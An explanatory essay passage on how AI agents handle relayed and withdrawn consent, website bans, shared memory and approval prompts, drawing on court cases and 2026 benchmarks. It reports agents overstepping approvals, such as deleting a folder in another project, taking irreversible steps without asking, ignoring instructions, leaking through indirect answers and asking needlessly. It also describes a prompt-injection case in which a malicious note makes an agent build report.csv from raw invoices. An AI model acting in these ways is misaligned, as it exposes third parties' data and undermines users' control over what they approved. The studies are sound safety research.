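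In Maya's case, the main agent can tell its subagent to format a file, but it can't consent for Tom. The subagent should check Tom's email thread before it sends anything, or return the job to the main agent if it can't open the thread.

OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec. In its 2025 versions, instructions in quoted text, attachments and tool outputs had no authority by default, although someone with authority could delegate it. That rule determines who may instruct the model. Anthropic's document also covers claims that somebody else has approved. The difference matters because "Tom has agreed" is a claim rather than an instruction, so a model could obey only Maya and still be wrong about whether Tom has agreed.

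Reports from people need the same care. When Maya types "Tom's fine with it", she may be sincere, but Tom might have told her only that she could mention the result to her own doctor. Conditions can be lost with each retelling. Her message gives the agent a reason to ask Tom, and perhaps to prepare a draft without his result, but not permission to disclose it. The agent can rely on her word for something trivial, such as whether Tom would mind a call at six.

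A key or password can make a false report more convincing. In *Illinois v. Rodriguez* (1990), a woman let police into a flat with her own key and called it "our" apartment, though she had moved out weeks earlier. The US Supreme Court held that such a search can be lawful if the police reasonably believed she had authority to let them in. An agent has less excuse for such a mistake because it can usually check. If Tom once shared a health account with Maya and her password still works, that isn't evidence that he agrees to her using it now.

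Withdrawing consent requires less evidence than giving it, so a secondhand report is enough to make the agent pause. If Maya's mother writes that Tom has changed his mind, the agent should stop and ask him. This doesn't give her a veto, because Tom can correct the report.

### When the website refuses

The refusal may also come from a party with no stake in the data. Suppose clinic B's website forbids AI agents and Maya tells her agent to use it anyway. *Facebook v. Power Ventures* is the best-known American case on whether a user's permission is enough. Power ran a website that let people see their contacts from several social networks on one page. Its users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, and it sent promotional messages through those accounts. Facebook told Power in writing to stop, but Power continued.

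In 2016, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that this violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Mondaq summarises the rule as allowing a platform to revoke an outsider's access even if users have shared their credentials. The court compared Power to someone who borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and visits the bank with a shotgun. Once the bank has thrown him out, the friend's permission doesn't let him back in. But the court held that breaking a website's terms of use doesn't by itself violate the Act.

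Amazon relied on this case against Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an AI assistant that can shop for the user. Amazon told Perplexity before and after the launch that Perplexity's agents weren't allowed in its store. It sued in November 2025 and won an injunction in March 2026, which the Ninth Circuit lifted on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, explained that the Act punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's. The assistant works in the browser on the user's own machine. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon, with the assistant as a tool.

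The court did not decide whether a user's permission overrides a website's refusal, because it found that Amazon would probably fail at the earlier step of proving access. It limited the decision to the facts before it and left open other claims, including those for civil wrongs. It also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

Amazon asked the court to reconsider (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026), but on 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The company then turned to contract law. Constantin reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026) that on the evening of 20 September Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, with a notice that an unauthorised agent violates conditions "to which our customers have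 agreed". The next day, it filed an amended complaint against Perplexity.

If the user is the one who accesses the site, the user may also be the one who breaks the contract, so Maya could lose her account with clinic B because of something her agent did. The legal position may also depend on where the agent runs. An agent that works in her own browser resembles Comet, while one that logs in to the clinic from its company's servers is more like Power. The 2016 decision is therefore a greater risk for the company behind the second agent.

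In either case, the agent should stop at a clear refusal, tell Maya and suggest another way to reach the clinic, such as a phone call. A notice barring agents counts as a refusal, unlike a page that fails to load. Most of the models in Munirathinam's tests already respected such notices at least some of the time. The agent also shouldn't disguise itself as a human visitor. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity centred on the assistant's failure to identify itself, which made it harder to block.

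A reasonable argument against giving website owners the last word is that Amazon, which has its own AI shopping agents, could use a refusal to keep out competitors. The Ninth Circuit thought that an injunction would "impair consumer choice". Constantin quotes Amazon's reply that applications which buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about whether to take part. Both arguments have some force for shopping. In medicine, a website's owner controls access to the site, but that doesn't give it a say over the patient's information. If Maya's hospital bars agents from its portal, she can still request a copy of her letters under the GDPR and give it to the agent herself.

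### One agent, many people

An agent may also work for a family, hospital ward or office and store what everyone tells it in one memory. *GateMem* (2026) tests whether such an agent can keep track of who may know what. It contains 91 invented histories set in hospitals, offices, schools and homes, averaging 13 people and 223 messages or events each. Facts and access rules change along the way, and some people ask the agent to forget things. The researchers question the agent at 2,218 points in total, each time as one of the people in the history.

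Some questions deserve a full answer. Others come from someone who isn't entitled to the information, or ask about something the agent should have forgotten. The combined score multiplies three shares: legitimate questions answered properly (U), access tests passed (1 − A) and forgetting tests passed (1 − F). An agent can't score well by refusing everyone or by answering everyone. With the complete history in view, GPT-5.4 got these results:

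| Setting | Legitimate questions answered properly | Access tests failed | Forgetting tests failed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 91.4% | 10.4% | 2.3% | 80.1% |
| Education | 85.6% | 12.8% | 7.8% | 68.8% |
| Office | 89.6% | 33.9% | 4.5% | 56.5% |
| Household | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 54.0% |

The household results matter most for a family like Maya's, and they are the lowest. This may be because relatives rarely write down who is allowed to know what.

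Agents that searched a store of past messages usually did worse than those with the full history. In the medical setting, GPT-5.4 with a plain search failed 25.0% of the access tests. Adding information about the requester and the access rules to the search cut the failure rate to 10.9%, but the share of legitimate questions it answered properly fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. For example, a weaker model using that method refused a pharmacist who asked for a patient's current medication.

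Many of the leaks were indirect. In one test, a relative asked whether a chart was the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. Two memory systems classed their answers as partly withheld, but each named one of the two options. Agents also revealed information they should have forgotten when asked yes-or-no questions. If Tom's result were in a shared memory, a cousin might learn it by asking, "Is Tom's test the reason Maya is seeing a specialist?"

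Another AI model graded the tests, but its results closely matched those of human reviewers on a sample. The tests are easier than real life in one respect, because the software gives the agent the confirmed identity of whoever is asking, whereas an agent that reads email often has to work out whether "T." is Tom. The forgetting tests check only what the agent reveals in its answers, so a system could pass them with the deleted information still on its disks.

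*GateMem* measures what agents tell people. It doesn't test whether an agent stops an action when a third party withdraws consent, what it does when two people with an equal say give opposite instructions, or whether it accepts one person's word for another's consent. A test of Tom's case would need all three, because Maya still wants the file sent, Tom has written to one agent that he doesn't want it sent, and another agent has a brief in which he agrees.

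## How often should an agent ask again?

An agent that never asks again will sometimes act on a permission that has ended, but if it asks before every step, people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue, and other researchers call it consent fatigue.

### What repeated questions do to the answers

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure proves little by itself. In a more informative experiment, 1,053 paid testers saw a prompt for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session. They refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their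 own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, but that doesn't explain why they did worse as the session went on.

People also switch the questions off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

The kind of question seems to affect how carefully users answer. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval. Maya is probably more likely to read one question at 10:00 about which clinics may see her letters than the fiftieth request to open a file. So a needless question takes a few seconds and also makes a careless answer to the next one more likely.

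In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check, called auto mode, which blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. But a generally harmless action can still go beyond what this user agreed to. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) replayed 50 real sessions through auto mode, which stopped only 6 of the 291 actions that exceeded what the user had approved. In one session, the agent had permission to work in one project but deleted a folder in another. The comparison favours the researchers' own system because both use the same definition of exceeding an approval. Still, an email to clinic B with Tom's result attached would look just as ordinary at 10:31.

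### What users complain about

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities where people discuss AI agents. A language model found 4,367 posts about agents that had handled a task in a way the user didn't want. These posts described 6,623 failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories, including these:

| What the agent did | Reports | Share of all reported failures |
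|---|---|---|
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Went beyond the task | 498 | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |
| Kept to its plan after circumstances changed | 35 | 0.5% |

Complaints that an agent failed to ask a question made up 4.2% of all complaints, more than three times the share about needless questions. Nobody counted the tasks that went well, so we can't tell from these figures how often agents fail to ask. The posts came largely from programmers, and in a validation sample the language model missed about a third of the failures that human readers found.

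People also post about what upsets them, and a deleted database is more upsetting than an unnecessary question. In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users rated needless questions 1.9 out of 5 for severity, compared with 4.2 for bypassing a security control. The number of respondents who had experienced each type of failure was almost unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit.

The failure in the last row of the table is the closest to a stale permission. Its figure may be small because such failures are rare, or because users seldom find out about them. Across the 23 categories, participants expected the failures they considered more serious to be harder to notice.

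### How well do models decide when to ask?

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) measured both kinds of mistake. Each of its 156 scenarios gives a model an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission ("May I permanently delete this one?"), request a missing fact ("Which of the two reports do you mean?") or refuse.

The researcher used 48 pairs of scenarios. The two scenarios in each pair differed in one feature: whether the user had requested the action, how much was at stake, whether the action could be undone, or whether other people would see the result. In one pair, the agent moves a thumbnail image to the trash in one scenario and permanently deletes it in the other.

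Three computer-science students labelled every scenario, and the majority's choice served as the standard. They split two to one on 70 of the 149 scenarios that had a majority, so the standard is an informed opinion and reasonable people could disagree with it. Ten models took the test, including these four:

| Model | Acted when the students wouldn't have | Held back when the students would have acted |
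|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.8% | 25.8% |

The ten models differed much more in how often they acted too freely than in how often they held back needlessly. All of them acted less often when an action was irreversible, but they acted about as often whether or not other people would see the result. That is worrying for an agent that handles medical letters, though only three families of scenarios tested each feature.

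Every model asked less often when it carried out 48 of the tasks with tools than when it only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two tests differed in several ways, including that the test with tools never mentioned permission, so the cause is unclear. But a developer can't find out how often an agent will ask by showing the model a list of actions and having it say what it would do.

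The wording of the question also mattered. When the researcher answered "Yes, go ahead with that action", the agents acted after 117 of 120 simple permission questions, but after only a third of the questions about timing. An agent should therefore ask a question that a plain yes or no fully answers.

The three models tested scored between 97.3% and 100% when a written policy determined the right answer, and all six of their errors were needless questions. A rule such as "ask before sending Tom's result to anyone he hasn't named" should therefore work better than leaving the model to decide how sensitive the result is.

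### Permissions that start narrow and widen

Many agents offer only two ways to approve an action, "allow once" and "always allow". The first leads to more questions, and the second may cover everything the tool can do. Li and colleagues built a system called ConLeash that offers choices in between.

ConLeash sits between the agent and its tools and describes each tool call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is and what the action does. It allows a call if, on all four properties, the call stays within a boundary the user has already approved. It blocks calls that break a standing rule set by the user, such as "never send files outside this folder", and asks the user about the rest.

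Each question offers the user a choice of narrower or broader permissions. If Maya's agent used ConLeash, it might let her approve one letter for clinic A, all her hospital letters for clinic A, or all her hospital letters for any clinic on her shortlist. If she chose the first, the agent would have to ask again before sending a second letter, and she could then choose a broader permission.

Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and an ordinary approval screen, and only three said they normally read approval prompts carefully. They gave lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3% with the ordinary screen. Every lasting permission in ConLeash had limits, so the higher rate does not necessarily mean people were less cautious. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls through without asking again, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. The study was small, and it recorded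 what people chose more than whether they would later have regretted it.

ConLeash's rules can't express time limits such as "allow for today", which is a serious weakness when consent changes. A rule that Tom approved at 10:05 wouldn't expire by itself. The software would need to link each rule to the permission record so that his withdrawal at 10:30 also cancelled the rule.

### Showing what an action completes

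A question can also fail by leaving out what the person needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file named report.csv. The agent then asks whether it may send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the user has no reason to refuse.

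The researchers designed an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original limit word for word, the exact file and recipient, and what the action would complete, with statements such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." Each statement links to the events behind it. A separate monitor records these events, so the screen doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work.

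Eighty volunteers each used one of four screens to judge six unsafe requests and six harmless ones.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
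| The Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, and it is uncertain whether it worked better. After adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either screen.

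Each person made only 12 decisions, so the study doesn't show whether the ledger would still help after 50. A decision took about half a minute, so the ledger suits a few important questions rather than every tool call.

For clinic B, such a screen should show Maya the message "This file contains Tom's test result. Tom withdrew his agreement at 10:30." But even with the best screen, almost a quarter of the unsafe requests got through. When the monitor blocked actions itself, the share of unsafe actions that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. If the software already has a record of Tom's withdrawal, it should block the file instead of asking Maya to approve it.

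### What the developers' general rules leave to judgment

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution leave many decisions about asking to the model. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of the 29 October 2026 revision, says that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

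Under the revised Model Spec, OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct the model within them, and users direct it within the developers' limits, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model should account for the foreseeable consequences of its actions and use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. The document is firmer on oversight, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the model should make errors and risks visible and shouldn't evade monitoring, correction or shutdown.

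The model therefore has less room for judgment when it is told to stop than when it must decide whether to pause and ask. At 10:31, two of the document's five values could conflict. Faithfulness to human intent might be a reason to send the file, since Maya asked for it, while care for the people affected is a reason to withhold Tom's result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

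Under Anthropic's constitution, a model should check consequential approvals relayed by another agent, but it still has to judge which ones are consequential. Anthropic's auto mode leaves less to judgment in some cases. Its check should never approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. Users who want to do that have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

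Models followed written policies well in DelegationBench, so developers should write fixed rules for any case they can describe in advance, such as a new recipient. Agents still need to use judgment for messages like "hold on".

### A rule for asking again

Before it relies on a permission, an agent should check the permission record and any unread messages. What it does next depends on the state of the permission and on whether the action can be undone:

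| State of the permission | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| It covers the action and is recent | Act | Act |
| It covers the action but is old | Act and report it | Ask first |
| It doesn't cover the purpose or recipient, or is in doubt | Ask first | Ask first |
| It has been withdrawn or has expired | Don't act | Don't act |

Disclosing personal data always counts as hard to undo.

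If the person named a period, the permission counts as recent until that period ends. Otherwise, how long it counts as recent depends on the possible harm. With the invented figures from the staleness calculation, a question that costs €5 becomes worth asking after about six minutes. If the agent first reads an inbox that would reveal 90% of withdrawals, the wait rises to about an hour, so checking messages lets the agent ask much less often.

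The agent should ask the person whose consent is missing and tell them what the action would complete. If it can't reach them, it should continue with work that doesn't depend on their answer and never treat their silence as consent. It may also take a temporary step that its existing permissions cover, such as reserving an appointment with free cancellation.

Maya's morning is an easy test. At 10:20, the permissions cover clinic A and are at most 20 minutes old, so the agent sends the file without asking. At 10:31, Tom has withdrawn consent, so the agent doesn't send his result to clinic B and doesn't need to ask Maya about it. At 10:40, the insurer is a new recipient with a new purpose, so the agent asks Maya. She gets only one question in forty minutes, so she can be expected to read it.

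In a harder case, Tom never withdraws. At 10:05 he agrees to clinics A and B, and at noon he boards a ten-hour flight without internet access. At 18:00, clinic C offers Maya an appointment for the next morning, but only if it receives Tom's result by 20:00. Maya writes, "Tom would obviously say yes."

She may well be right, but clinic C is a new recipient, the disclosure can't be undone, and Tom can't answer before 22:00. The agent should leave him a question he can answer with one word, offer clinic C only Maya's letters, and ask the clinic to hold the appointment until he lands. If the clinic refuses, Maya loses the appointment. If a doctor thinks the delay could endanger her, the agent should leave the decision to the doctors.

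The agent should wait for Tom's answer, although the strongest objection is that he would probably say yes and the delay leaves Maya worse off. If a probable yes were enough, an agent could send Tom's result to anyone whenever he was out of reach, and his decision to name only two clinics would do very little to limit who receives it.

The agent could have avoided most of this problem by asking Tom at 10:05, when he was still answering messages, to choose between "clinics A and B only" and "any clinic Maya consults for this second opinion, until tomorrow evening". If he had chosen the second, the agent could have sent his result to clinic C at 18:00, after checking that he hadn't written since.
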